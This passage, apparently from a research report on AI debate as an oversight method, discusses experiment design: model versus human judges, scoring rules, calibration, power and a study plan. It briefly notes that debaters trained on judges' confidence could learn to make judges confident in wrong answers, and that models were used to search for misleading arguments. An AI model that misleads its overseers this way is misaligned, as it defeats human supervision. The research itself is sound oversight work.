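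An experiment with model judges can also show the right direction of an effect but the wrong size. In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate beat consultancy by 22 points with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but by only 10 with human judges. A researcher who planned a human experiment from the model's result would have recruited far too few judges. The model was overconfident in its verdicts, while people judging the same debates were underconfident. People and models are also persuaded by different debaters, so a debater chosen to challenge a model may not be the hardest one for a person.

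Piloting with model judges can still show that a debater keeps conceding, that a question is answerable without a debate, or that the wording gives away which side is lying. Model judges can also search many arguments for ones that might mislead people, which is how Liu and colleagues used them. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers also judge some debates themselves, without knowing the answers. When Khan and colleagues did this, they quickly noticed debaters who repeated quotations or ignored their opponents.

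Pilots with model judges cannot show whether people reach the truth more often with debate, how large the benefit is, which rhetoric misleads them, or how readily they give up a false belief. Before relying on a model to answer any of these questions, an experimenter would have to compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same transcripts, including those people judged wrongly, and repeat the comparison for each new judge model or kind of debater. A study of debate as a training method with a model as the judge is an exception, because the model is part of the system being tested and its mistakes matter whether or not people share them.

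## Paying for and scoring judges' confidence

When an experiment records only verdicts, a judge who is 51 per cent sure of the true answer and one who is 99 per cent sure both count as right. If debate moved judges from 51 to 99 per cent, their measured accuracy would not change. Experimenters can detect this improvement by asking judges for a probability, which also shows when judges grow surer of a wrong answer.

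Confidence also matters when people use debate to label training data, because they could leave out the verdicts that judges were unsure of or send those questions to more judges. Michael and colleagues expect that on some questions the best arguments on both sides will be too complex for the judge to follow. On those questions, a judge who reports 95 per cent for the wrong answer adds a mistake to the data that nobody has a reason to check, while a judge who reports 50 per cent does little harm.

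### What the payments reward

Three of the studies with human judges gave them quite different reasons to try hard.

| Study | Pay | Gain from being right 70% of the time instead of 50% | Does stated confidence affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if right | 8 cents on top of 35 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | $4.50 for the session, plus $0.50 if right | 10 cents on top of $4.75 | No |
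| Michael and colleagues | Hourly wage, whatever the score | Nothing | Yes, through a leaderboard |

Parrish and colleagues kept the base pay low and the bonus high to discourage guessing. They estimated that a judge who took 90 seconds per question and was right 65 per cent of the time would earn $16.40 an hour, or 41 cents per question. But a guesser would average 35 cents per question, and so could make $42 an hour by guessing every 30 seconds. A bonus for right answers can reward speed more than care, so the study also needed its attention checks.

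Liu and colleagues' participants judged only one debate and had to wait for each speech, so they could not profit from guessing quickly in the same way. Their small bonus depended only on the verdict, so rating their confidence on a seven-point scale did not affect their earnings. Slides by the economists Healy and Kagel list the usual drawbacks of unpaid reports as more noise and more default answers such as 50 per cent.

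The two-turn study that let judges abstain gave them a financial reason to reveal whether their confidence was above a threshold, but not how far above it.

Michael and colleagues ranked judges by an average score that depends on the full probability. Such a leaderboard may encourage people who care about coming first to take risks. Under this score, a judge who says 99 per cent when 90 is honest gains about 0.14 for each right verdict and loses about 3.3 for each wrong one. Exaggerating lowers the judge's score on average, but over ten such debates there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that every verdict is right, and the judge then finishes above an equally good colleague who was honest.

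### Why the logarithmic score is proper

The obvious way to reward confidence is to pay in proportion to the probability that the judge gave to the true answer. This fails. Suppose a judge believes answer A with probability *q* and reports *p*. The expected payment is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*.

When *q* is above one half, this rises with *p*, so a judge who is 60 per cent sure does best by claiming to be certain.

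A proper scoring rule is one under which honest reporting gives the best expected score. The logarithmic rule pays log₂ of the probability on the true answer, so the expected score is

*q* log₂ *p* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The slope of this expression with respect to *p* is proportional to

*q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*).

The slope of the expected score is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero when they are equal, and negative when *p* is above *q*, so the expected score peaks only at the honest report. A judge who is 70 per cent sure has an expected score of −0.88 for reporting 70 per cent, −0.92 for reporting 80, −1 for reporting 50, and −2.00 for reporting 99.

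The scoring rule remains proper when Michael and colleagues subtract 0.05 for each extra round, because the number of rounds is already fixed when the judge gives a final probability. They argue that judges also have no reason to misstate their beliefs to the debaters during the debate. That is less certain, because only the final probability is scored, so a judge could pretend to favour one side to make the other search harder for evidence. In feedback sessions, participants recommended a similar tactic for consultancies, which was to confront the consultant with a story that supports the opposite answer.

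The logarithm also has no lower limit. A judge who gives the true answer a probability of 1 per cent scores −6.6, and one who gives it zero scores minus infinity. Experimenters who use the rule need to cap the probabilities that judges can enter.

### The price of another round

A judge who knows nothing and reports 50 per cent scores log₂(0.5) = −1, and a judge who is certain and right scores 0. The difference is one bit, the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Each extra round deducts 0.05 bits from the score, so another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to add more than that.

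For a judge at 50 per cent, that means expecting the round to move them to about 63 per cent for one answer or the other. Michael and colleagues chose the penalty partly by calculating that a two-point rise would offset it for a judge at 90 per cent. But a judge who expects the next round to raise their confidence should raise it now, because an honest 90 per cent already averages over the possible rises and falls. If the round is equally likely to move the judge to 92 or to 88, it improves their expected score by only about 0.003 bits. It has to move them by about eight points either way to offset the penalty. The penalty was therefore stiffer for confident judges than intended, which may have contributed to the debates that judges ended too soon.

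Michael and colleagues measured information as log₂ of the ratio of the judge's final to initial probability on the true answer, averaged per round. The first three columns of figures below are theirs. The fourth adds back 0.05 for every round, the most the penalty can have subtracted. The last shows the score, before any penalty, of a judge with the same accuracy who always reported that accuracy as their confidence.

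| Condition | Accuracy | Bits per round | Average score | Score without the penalty | Score from always reporting the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 0.01 | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 0.00 | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 0.01 | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

An average round of human debate raised judges' scores by more than the penalty for the round, but an average round in the other three conditions did not. Judges in those conditions would have scored higher by reporting 50 per cent at the start and stopping there. Consultancies ran longer, which lowers the average per round if most of the information comes early, but human debates also gave more information in total. Multiplying the average by the number of rounds gives about 0.24 bits for a human debate and about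 0.04 for a human consultancy.

Michael and colleagues attribute the scores below −1 to the round penalty, but this seems to explain only part of the problem. The fourth column shows that even without the penalty, judges who were right in 74 per cent of human consultancies scored no better than someone who always said 50, so their confidence must have been badly placed. A wrong verdict at 99 per cent loses 5.6 points compared with a coin flip, while a right one gains just under 1, so a single confident mistake cancels nearly six confident successes. "Bits per round" therefore measures what judges made of the arguments, and an overconfident judge may score badly on a transcript that contains plenty of information.

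### When judges misread the incentives

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reports score best on average, but judges may not realise this or may care about something else. If the score is paid in money, a risk-averse judge can shade a report towards 50 per cent to narrow the gap between the good and bad payouts. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that ordinary proper rules, such as the quadratic rule, work only for people who are neutral about risk. The binarized scoring rule is designed to avoid this problem by rewarding judges with chances of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report honestly.

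Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their beliefs honestly. They told students the probability that a randomly chosen urn was the red one and then asked them to report it, so the honest answer was known. A student who reported *p* won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)² if the urn was red and 1 − *p*² if it was blue. The table shows the chances of winning when the true probability of red is 80 per cent.

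| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Understating the odds by ten points lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, and it makes the bad outcome look much better. Students who saw such numbers often moved their reports towards 50. An earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), gives an error rate above 40 per cent with full information and reports that 15 per cent of students were consistently truthful. Students who saw no numbers made fewer false reports, and their errors did not lean towards the middle. In another group, false reports were rare at first but became more common as feedback after each round revealed the payoffs.

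Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the pull towards the middle, but only by reanalysing the original data. Danz and colleagues review experiments on other rules in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024) and conclude that the most popular ones discourage truthful reports.

This kind of distortion can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. As in the original, men were more overconfident than women when the experimenters withheld the payoff numbers, but the difference disappeared when they showed them. A pull towards 50 per cent could similarly hide a real difference in judges' confidence between debate and consultancy.

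Michael and colleagues' judges saw this sort of information in a bar chart, which showed the score they would get if either answer turned out to be right. The logarithmic rule also penalises small misreports very little. A judge who is 80 per cent sure but reports 70 lowers their expected score by only about 0.04 points. But these judges were too confident at the top of the scale, which a pull towards the middle would not produce. They were also competing for a place on a leaderboard and weighing arguments, for which nobody could tell them the true odds. The urn experiments are therefore a reason to test the instructions in a pilot, but they do not show that these particular scores are wrong.

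The simplest alternative is to tell judges that honest reports will give them the best average score, and to show the formula only to those who ask. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this reassurance the intimidation method and cites an experiment in which it led to more accurate reports than proper scoring. The review warns that the reassurance can be deceptive under rules where honesty gives the best average score only if everyone else is honest. The reassurance is true when a proper rule scores judges against known answers.

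Asking judges for a verdict and then paying them for the accuracy of their confidence in it can also change the verdict itself. Pęski and Stewart (2025) study when this happens in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*. A judge who faces four answers may be torn between two of them but know that a third is wrong. The judge can get a perfect confidence score by choosing the third and reporting zero confidence in it. If that score is worth more than the bonus for a right verdict, the judge will choose an answer they know to be false. Judges gain nothing by doing this when there are two answers and the scoring rule is symmetrical, because being 80 per cent sure that one is right is the same as being 80 per cent sure that the other is wrong. Asking only for a probability on each answer, as Michael and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

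### Three measures on ten invented judgements

Researchers usually summarise judges' reported confidence in one of three ways. The ten judgements below are invented. Each question has two answers, and the confidence is the probability that the judge gave to the answer they chose.

| Judgement | Confidence | Verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | Wrong | 0.292 |
| 2 | 56% | Right | 0.194 |
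| 3 | 64% | Right | 0.130 |
| 4 | 66% | Wrong | 0.436 |
| 5 | 74% | Right | 0.068 |
| 6 | 76% | Right | 0.058 |
| 7 | 84% | Right | 0.026 |
| 8 | 86% | Right | 0.020 |
| 9 | 94% | Right | 0.004 |
| 10 | 96% | Wrong | 0.922 |

The Brier score is the average of (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability on the true answer. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The squared errors here add up to 2.146, so the Brier score is 0.215. Judgement 10 accounts for 43 per cent of the total. Like the logarithmic rule, the Brier score is proper, but its penalty for a single mistake is never more than 1.

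Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. The researcher sorts the judgements into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each by the number of judgements in its bin. With bins ten points wide, each bin here holds two judgements. In the lowest bin, average confidence is 55 per cent and accuracy is 50 per cent, so the difference is 5 points. The other differences are 15, 25, 15 and 45 points. The average is 21 points, which researchers would report as 0.21.

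Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the verdicts that remain after discarding those below a confidence threshold. Researchers report it with coverage, the share of verdicts they kept. The ten verdicts are 70 per cent accurate overall. A threshold of 75 per cent keeps five of them, of which four are right, so selective accuracy is 80 per cent at 50 per cent coverage. A threshold of 90 per cent keeps only two, and selective accuracy drops to 50 per cent because one of them is the confident mistake.

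### How calibration error can mislead

The same judgements can produce very different calibration errors depending on the choice of bins. With all ten invented judgements in a single bin, average confidence is 75 per cent and accuracy is 70 per cent, so the error is only 0.05, because the overconfident and underconfident verdicts cancel out. With bins one point wide, each judgement has its own bin, where accuracy is either 0 or 100 per cent, and the error is 0.38.

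Small samples push the measure up. Even a perfectly calibrated judge will be a little luckier or unluckier than expected in each bin, and the calculation counts every difference as an error. For a bin with *n* judgements and true accuracy *c*, the average difference from luck alone is roughly

0.8 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*).

Even a perfectly calibrated judge who makes ten judgements at 75 per cent confidence will show a calibration error of 0.11 on average, by chance. Researchers should therefore compare conditions with the same bins and similar numbers of judgements, or simulate a perfectly calibrated judge and report the resulting error.

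A judge can also have a low calibration error without being useful. If each answer is true equally often, a judge who always says 50 per cent has a calibration error of zero but gives the supervisor no information. A judge who always picks the right answer, but with 80 per cent confidence, has an error of 0.20 and is much more useful to the supervisor. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with 0.25 for the first judge and 0.04 for the second.

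Something like the first case occurred in practice. When Michael and colleagues included the probabilities judges gave during a session as well as at the end, debates by GPT-4 had the lowest calibration error of the four conditions. The researchers attributed this to the many judges who stayed between 50 and 60 per cent.

The Brier score has the opposite weakness as a measure of calibration, because accuracy improves it too. Khan and colleagues report lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy and take this as a sign of better calibration, but debate's higher accuracy would have lowered the score even if calibration had stayed the same. If two perfectly calibrated judges always report their exact accuracy, and one is right 88 per cent of the time and the other 78, their Brier scores are *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy, which gives 0.11 and 0.17. The paper's plots of confidence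 against accuracy are better evidence of calibration, and they show that judges were underconfident in debates.

### Confidence in debate and in consultancy

Michael and colleagues found that judges' final verdicts had a calibration error of 0.11 in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy. With GPT-4, the errors were 0.16 in debate and 0.17 in consultancy. Chance inflates the measured error more in a smaller sample, and there were fewer human consultancies (96) than human debates (154). If the verdicts were spread evenly over five bins, perfectly calibrated judges would have shown errors of about 0.06 in the debates and 0.07 in the consultancies. The difference in sample size therefore explains perhaps 0.01 or 0.02 of the 0.06 gap between human debate and human consultancy.

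When judges were less than 90 per cent confident, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges' accuracy and Brier scores both varied more in consultancy than in debate.

Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident in every condition when they reported confidence above 90 per cent. When judges of human debates were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right 88 per cent of the time. A supervisor would be most inclined to accept these verdicts without checking them.

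Khan and colleagues' judges could not make this mistake to the same degree, because the study limited them to probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. This limit keeps the logarithmic score from going below −4.3. It also creates some underconfidence, since a judge who is certain and always right must still say 95. Because of the limit, we can't tell whether these judges would have been overconfident in the range where Michael and colleagues' judges were. Reported confidence in the chosen answer started at 55 per cent in Khan and colleagues' study, so a judge who had no idea apparently had to favour one answer slightly.

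The other two studies that asked for confidence used scales that are not probabilities. Carro and colleagues had participants rate their confidence from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (extremely confident). Someone who picks the likelier of two answers must think it at least 50 per cent probable, so a rating of 30 can't be a probability. Researchers can rank such ratings, but they can't calculate a Brier score or a calibration error without first deciding what probability each rating represents. The same is true of the seven-point scale that Liu and colleagues used.

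### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Selective accuracy needs only a ranking of verdicts by confidence, so it works with any of these scales. The table shows what happened when researchers discarded the less confident verdicts.

| Study | All verdicts | Threshold | Accuracy of verdicts kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | 88% | 75% | 94% | 65% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 84% | 95% | 88% | Not reported |
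| Carro and colleagues, debate and discussion groups | 61.3% | 85 out of 100 | 75.0% | 27.6% |

Out of 100 static debates in Khan and colleagues' study, about 12 verdicts were wrong. The threshold kept 65 verdicts, of which about 4 were wrong. It discarded the other 35, of which about 8 were wrong and about 27 (77 per cent) were right. Whether discarding them is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does compared with the expense of asking another judge. Khan and colleagues found that debate was more accurate than consultancy at every threshold.

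Carro and colleagues' judges were much less accurate to begin with, and their confidence was a weaker guide to whether a verdict was right. Accuracy was 74.0 per cent at a confidence threshold of 75 and only one point higher at 85. Verdicts below 85 were right about 56 per cent of the time, not far from guessing. Only about 60 people met the higher threshold, so the 75 per cent figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The figures also combine people who only read a debate with people who later discussed it, although everyone rated their confidence before any discussion.

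A confidence rating of 85 can correspond to different accuracy in different studies. A supervisor has to use questions with known answers to learn how accurate a particular group of judges is at each rating, choose a threshold, and then apply it to new questions. Researchers should do the same when they report selective accuracy. If they try many thresholds on one set of verdicts and publish the best result, some of the gain will be luck.

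The threshold may also stop working when the debaters change. None of these debaters was trained against its human judges. If a model's reward rises with the probability a judge gives its answer, training could teach it to make judges confident in wrong answers, and the threshold does not filter out confident errors.

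## Sample size, analysis and a worked study plan

An experiment with good questions, skilled debaters and careful judges can still mislead if it has too few judgements or compares them incorrectly.

### How many judgements

Power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power and count a result as significant when *p* is below 0.05. If judges' true accuracy is *p*₁ in one condition and *p*₂ in the other, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is about

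(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Michael and colleagues found accuracies of 84 per cent in human debate and 74 per cent in human consultancy. With those values, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.1344 + 0.1924)/0.01, or about 256 judgements per condition. The table shows how quickly this number grows as the difference in accuracy shrinks.

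| Debate | Comparison condition | Judgements needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 74% | 101 |
| 84% | 74% | 256 |
| 79% | 74% | 1,124 |

Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. With those numbers, the standard error of the difference (its typical error from chance alone) is

√(0.1344/154 + 0.1924/96) ≈ 5.4 points.

A significant result requires a difference of about 1.96 standard errors, or 10.5 points. If the true difference is 10 points, a study of this size has only a 46 per cent chance of producing a significant result.

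Their result was barely significant (*p* = 0.04). The published percentages and p-value are consistent with 130 correct verdicts out of 154 in debate and 71 out of 96 in consultancy. If one more debate judge had been wrong, *p* would have been about 0.06.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. If the true difference is 10 points, studies of this size that find a significant advantage for debate will estimate it at nearly 15 points on average, because estimates of 6 or 8 points don't reach significance. If the true difference is 5 points, only about one study in seven will find a significant advantage, and their estimates will average about 14 points. Readers who see mainly significant results will then think debate works better than it does. A researcher who plans a new study around the 15-point estimate will recruit fewer than half the judges needed to detect a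 10-point difference.

A power calculation is useful only if the effect size it assumes is realistic. Carro and colleagues assumed a standard "medium" effect and calculated that they needed at least 200 participants across five conditions. For answers that are either right or wrong, a medium effect between two conditions is a difference of about 25 percentage points, far more than most debate studies have found. Comparing the 92 people in their main debate condition with the 80 in consultancy requires a true difference of about 21 points to reach 80 per cent power. If the true difference is 10 points, the power is about 26 per cent.

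### Judgements that resemble each other

These calculations assume that judgements are independent. In practice, judgements of the same question tend to be right or wrong together because some questions are harder. Judgements by the same person also tend to be alike, and so do judgements of the same transcript, because a quotation the debaters left out is missing for every reader. A hundred judgements of one question therefore provide much less information about debate than one judgement of each of a hundred questions.

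The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. For questions, it is the share of the variation in right and wrong verdicts that comes from some questions being easier than others. Suppose judges are right 88 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy on individual questions has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then ρ is 0.10²/(0.88 × 0.12), or about 0.09.

If each question receives *m* judgements, the variance of the average accuracy is larger than it would be with independent judgements by a factor called the design effect:

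1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of judgements divided by the design effect. It tells us how many independent judgements would be equally informative. In their main test, Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements of 47 questions from 21 judges. Nearly every judge assessed every question once, since 21 × 47 is 987. That makes about 20 judgements per question and 45 per judge. The table shows the effective sample size if judgements were correlated only within questions or only within judges.

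| ρ | Effective sample size, grouped by question | Effective sample size, grouped by judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 953 | 953 |
| 0.05 | 485 | 296 |
| 0.10 | 325 | 175 |
| 0.20 | 196 | 96 |

Even a small correlation between judgements on the same topic matters when each topic has many judgements. Carro and colleagues describe their model judges' verdicts on the same topic as nearly uncorrelated, with ρ no higher than 0.04, and analyse them with tests that assume independence. But a typical run had 198 judgements on 10 topics, or 19.8 per topic. At a ρ of 0.04, the design effect is 1 + 18.8 × 0.04 = 1.75, which reduces the effective sample size from 198 to 113.

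These corrections apply to the accuracy of a single condition. A comparison between conditions needs less correction if both use the same questions and the same judges, because a hard question lowers accuracy in both and the effect cancels out in the difference. The remaining variation is in debate's advantage, which may be large on questions that one good quotation can settle and very small on others.

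This remaining variation could matter for results near the significance threshold. Khan and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy with *p* = 0.001 when judges read finished transcripts and *p* = 0.048 when they could ask questions. If those tests treated the judgements as independent, a design effect of just 1.2 on the difference would raise the p-values to about 0.003 and 0.07.

Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their main test assumes independence, and they checked whether the choice of question made much difference. If it did, verdicts on the same question would vary less than verdicts in general. They found no clear sign of this, but the check could have missed a moderate effect. There were only 1.45 human debates per question on average, so more than half of the questions had just one debate and could not contribute to the check.

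### Treating questions as a sample

A researcher usually wants to know whether debate would help other judges on other questions, so both the judges and the questions are samples from larger groups. In *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny argued that psychologists often allowed for variation between people but not between the stories, faces or words they showed them, and so found too many false positives. They recommended a model with crossed random effects, where "crossed" means that each judge sees many questions and many judges see each question.

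For a debate experiment, the model can be written as

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b* + *dX* + *u* + *u*′*X* + *w* + *w*′*X*.

Here *P* is the probability of a right verdict, and *X* is 1 in debate and 0 in the comparison condition. The average effect of debate is *d*. The judge's general skill is *u*, and *u*′ is how much more or less debate helps that judge than the average judge. The question's easiness is *w*, and *w*′ is how much more or less debate helps on that question than on the average question. The software estimates how much *u*, *u*′, *w* and *w*′ vary and accounts for that variation when calculating the uncertainty in *d*. If several judges read the same transcript, the model needs a term for transcripts too.

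Michael and colleagues fitted this model with terms for judges but not for questions or stories. Their estimates imply that a typical judge is about 86 per cent accurate in human debate and 75 per cent accurate in human consultancy (*p* = 0.0487). The p-value therefore accounts for how the results might vary with other judges, but not with other questions.

The terms for individual judges can also show how much accuracy varies between judges. In human debates, most judges had an estimated accuracy between about 79 and 91 per cent. In consultancies with GPT-4, the range was roughly 50 to 97 per cent, so some judges apparently knew how to catch GPT-4 lying and others were close to guessing. The range for GPT-4 is very uncertain because it comes from only 76 consultancies.

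Adding judges cannot make up for having too few questions. If the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of *s*, and the experiment uses *k* stories, this variation contributes a standard error of *s*/√*k* to the average effect, however many people take part. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 5 points for 4 stories, 1.5 for 47 and 0.7 for 200.

Liu and colleagues had 369 participants but only four detective stories. Their main model estimates one effect of rhetoric on verdicts and has no terms for stories. Within each story, they added rhetoric to each side equally often, so a story that favours one suspect does not distort the average. But they calculated the confidence interval for the 8.6-point effect (2.9 to 14.2) by resampling participants, which shows how much the estimate might change if new people judged debates about the same four stories. To cover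 new stories, the interval would have to be wider. If the effect varied between stories by the 10 points assumed above, four stories would give a 95 per cent margin of about 16 points either way, even with unlimited participants. (The multiplier is 3.2 instead of 1.96 because four stories also give a poor estimate of how much stories vary.)

The 64 debates with added rhetoric do not solve this problem, because the 16 debates from each story use the same evidence. They do show that the result is not limited to a few wordings that happened to produce it.

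### Significant in one condition but not the other

Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly after debate (*p* = 0.028) but not after consultancy (*p* = 1.0), and they summarise this as "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not". Neither test compares debate with consultancy, so these results don't show that debate works better.

Suppose one group gains 10 points and another gains 6, each with a standard error of 4. The first gain is significant (*p* = 0.01) and the second is not (*p* = 0.13). The gains differ by 4 points, with a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, so *p* for the difference is 0.48. These results give almost no reason to think the groups differ.

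Researchers comparing debate with consultancy have to test the difference directly. Carro and colleagues name two suitable tests in their methods, Fisher's exact test for final accuracy and the Mann–Whitney test for each person's change. But the direct comparison they report for human judges is between their two debate conditions, one where people answered the question debated and one where they answered a related question. Those conditions differed by 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from −15.0 to 13.3.

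Their published counts are enough to make the missing comparison. After debate, 53 of 92 people were right, with 19 wrong answers corrected and 4 right ones abandoned. After consultancy, 39 of 80 were right, with 16 corrected and 18 abandoned. The table shows three reasonable ways to analyse these counts.

| What the analysis compares | Debate's advantage | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 points | 0.25 |
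| Change from first answer to final answer | 19 points | 0.04 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted to the same starting accuracy | 12 points | 0.08 |

The results differ because the debate group started at 41 per cent accuracy and the consultancy group at 51. Comparing final accuracy ignores this gap. Comparing changes in accuracy adds all 10 points in debate's favour, although a group with more wrong answers also has more to correct. The third analysis calculates how accurate each group would have been if both had started at 46 per cent, the overall average, and had corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones at the observed rates. If people were randomly assigned to the conditions, all three analyses estimate the same effect, and the third is usually the most precise.

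The evidence therefore favours debate but is not conclusive. A researcher who had seen all three results could report only the second and claim a significant advantage, so it is important to choose the analysis before collecting the data. The evidence for improvement within the debate group is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.003 for the 19-to-4 split before correction for multiple tests.

### Running the conditions together

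None of these analyses can correct for differences between groups that existed from the start. The safest way to make groups comparable is to randomly assign judges or judgements to conditions during the same weeks. Carro and colleagues describe randomly assigning participants to questions within each topic, but not to conditions. They also adjusted pay during the study, and it averaged £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. If higher pay attracted more careful people or made them try harder, it could explain some of debate's apparent advantage.

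Consultancy started late in the study by Michael and colleagues, which raises a similar doubt. Their model with judge terms adjusts for each judge's skill, and so for changes in who took part, but not for changes in the same person over time. When the team began holding regular feedback sessions, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to handle consultants. This could have made consultancy look worse. But months of judging debates may also have made people better at judging consultancies, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

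Randomly assigning a condition to each judgement works better than giving each judge one condition for a week. A judge with 30 questions might get 10 in each of three conditions, in random order. Any improvement with practice then affects all the conditions about equally, and each judge's results can be compared across conditions. If a new condition becomes available halfway through, the researchers should restart the old ones alongside it and compare only the judgements made from that point on.

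### Keeping pilots separate from the test

A pilot lets researchers try different prompts, lengths and instructions, but the judgements they use to choose a version can't also serve as evidence of how well it works. Suppose a team tries seven versions of debate that are all equally good and measures the accuracy of each with a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 7 points above its true accuracy by luck.

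Khan and colleagues collected 2,362 human judgements over five weeks of trials while they were still changing the design, then ran the final test on questions they had set aside. The trials used more than twice as many judgements as the final test, and the whole study collected 6,476. A budget that covers only the final test is therefore likely to be far too small.

Using new judges also helps, though it matters less than using new questions. If the researchers improved the instructions by watching how particular people misunderstood them, those people may find the final version clearer than others would.

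### Preregistration and multiple tests

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusions and analysis before seeing the results. Liu and colleagues preregistered their study, and their list of changes to the plan shows where such plans tend to be vague.

Their plan excluded participants who failed "our comprehension check or our attention check" but did not define either check. In the study, the researchers made the comprehension check an entry requirement and added a limit on reading speed. Nearly all of the 31 people they later excluded were removed because of that limit, and only two had failed the check on the story. The limit was reasonable, but a preregistration should give the exact rule.

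They also dropped a planned comparison between people and language models, although they had the data for it, and expanded their second hypothesis into two. They explain both changes. Without the preregistration, readers could not have known about the dropped comparison.

A plan should also state when data collection will stop. Liu and colleagues set a target of 400 participants and paused at several points to check data quality. Pauses like these are harmless if nobody uses the results to decide when to stop. If a team tests its hypothesis at four equally spaced points and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 13 per cent.

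Testing several hypotheses has a similar effect. With four independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The Holm correction brings this back to 5 per cent. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and an adjusted value can never be lower than the one before it. Carro and colleagues used this correction, as did Liu and colleagues. For the four kinds of rhetoric that Liu and colleagues studied, the smallest p-value, for extra length, rose from 0.052 to 0.209 after correction, and the next, for anchoring, rose from 0.105 to 0.315.

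None of the four p-values was below 0.05 even before correction, so the correction was not the main obstacle. If each kind of rhetoric really shifted verdicts by the overall average of 8.6 points, an uncorrected test of a single kind had only about a one in three chance of reaching significance. One primary test with enough power is better than four tests that will each probably miss a real effect. Researchers can still report the other tests with confidence intervals and label them exploratory.

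### A plan for one study

The study planned below tests whether debaters' arguments help people who cannot read the source text more than the quotations alone would. None of the seven studies with human judges made this comparison with the text hidden. The planned study also repeats the usual comparison of debate with consultancy.

**Conditions.** In the debate condition, judges read a finished three-round debate in which each side writes up to 150 words per round and uses verified quotations from the story. In the quotation condition, judges see only the quotations from those debates, in the same order and labelled with the answer each side was defending. In the consultancy condition, judges read three rounds of up to 300 words from one adviser, with questions from a model. The adviser defends the true answer for half of the judges.

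**Questions.** The study uses 120 questions, each about a different story and each with a true answer and one tempting distractor. They come from the pool of 200 that Khan and colleagues drew from QuALITY, which leaves enough for a pilot with 30 others. The researchers generate two debates and two consultancies for each question with a current model that rarely concedes in the pilot. For each question, half of the debate judges see the true side first.

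**Judges.** The researchers recruit 90 people and give each of them 24 practice judgements with feedback. They keep 72 who meet a standard set in advance. Each of the 72 then judges 30 questions without feedback, 10 in each condition, in random order over the same four weeks. That makes 2,160 judgements, or 720 per condition, with six judges per question in each condition. Judges give a probability for each answer but cannot choose exactly 50 per cent, so every judgement counts as right or wrong.

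Two smaller groups from the same pool provide reference points. Forty people answer 30 questions each with no help, to check that the answers are hard to guess. The second group answers 40 of the questions after reading the full story, with three people answering each question, to estimate the ceiling on accuracy.

**Sample size.** The study aims to detect a difference as small as 8 percentage points, for example 84 per cent with debate and 76 per cent with quotations alone. The next table adds up the sources of uncertainty in that difference. The standard deviations for questions and judges are guesses, which the researchers should replace with estimates from earlier data if they can.

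| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance (points squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in individual verdicts | (84 × 16 + 76 × 24)/720 | 4.4 |
| Arguments help more on some questions (standard deviation 15 points) | 15²/120 | 1.9 |
| Arguments help some judges more (standard deviation 10 points) | 10²/72 | 1.4 |
| Total | | 7.7 |

The standard error is √7.7, or about 2.8 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 5.4 points either side of the estimate. The study has 82 per cent power to detect a true difference of 8 points, but only about 45 per cent power to detect one of 5 points.

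The study's power depends heavily on the number of questions. If the 72 judges each judged the same 30 questions, the total would still be 2,160 judgements, but the variance from questions would rise from 1.9 to 7.5 and the power to detect an 8-point difference would fall from 82 to 59 per cent.

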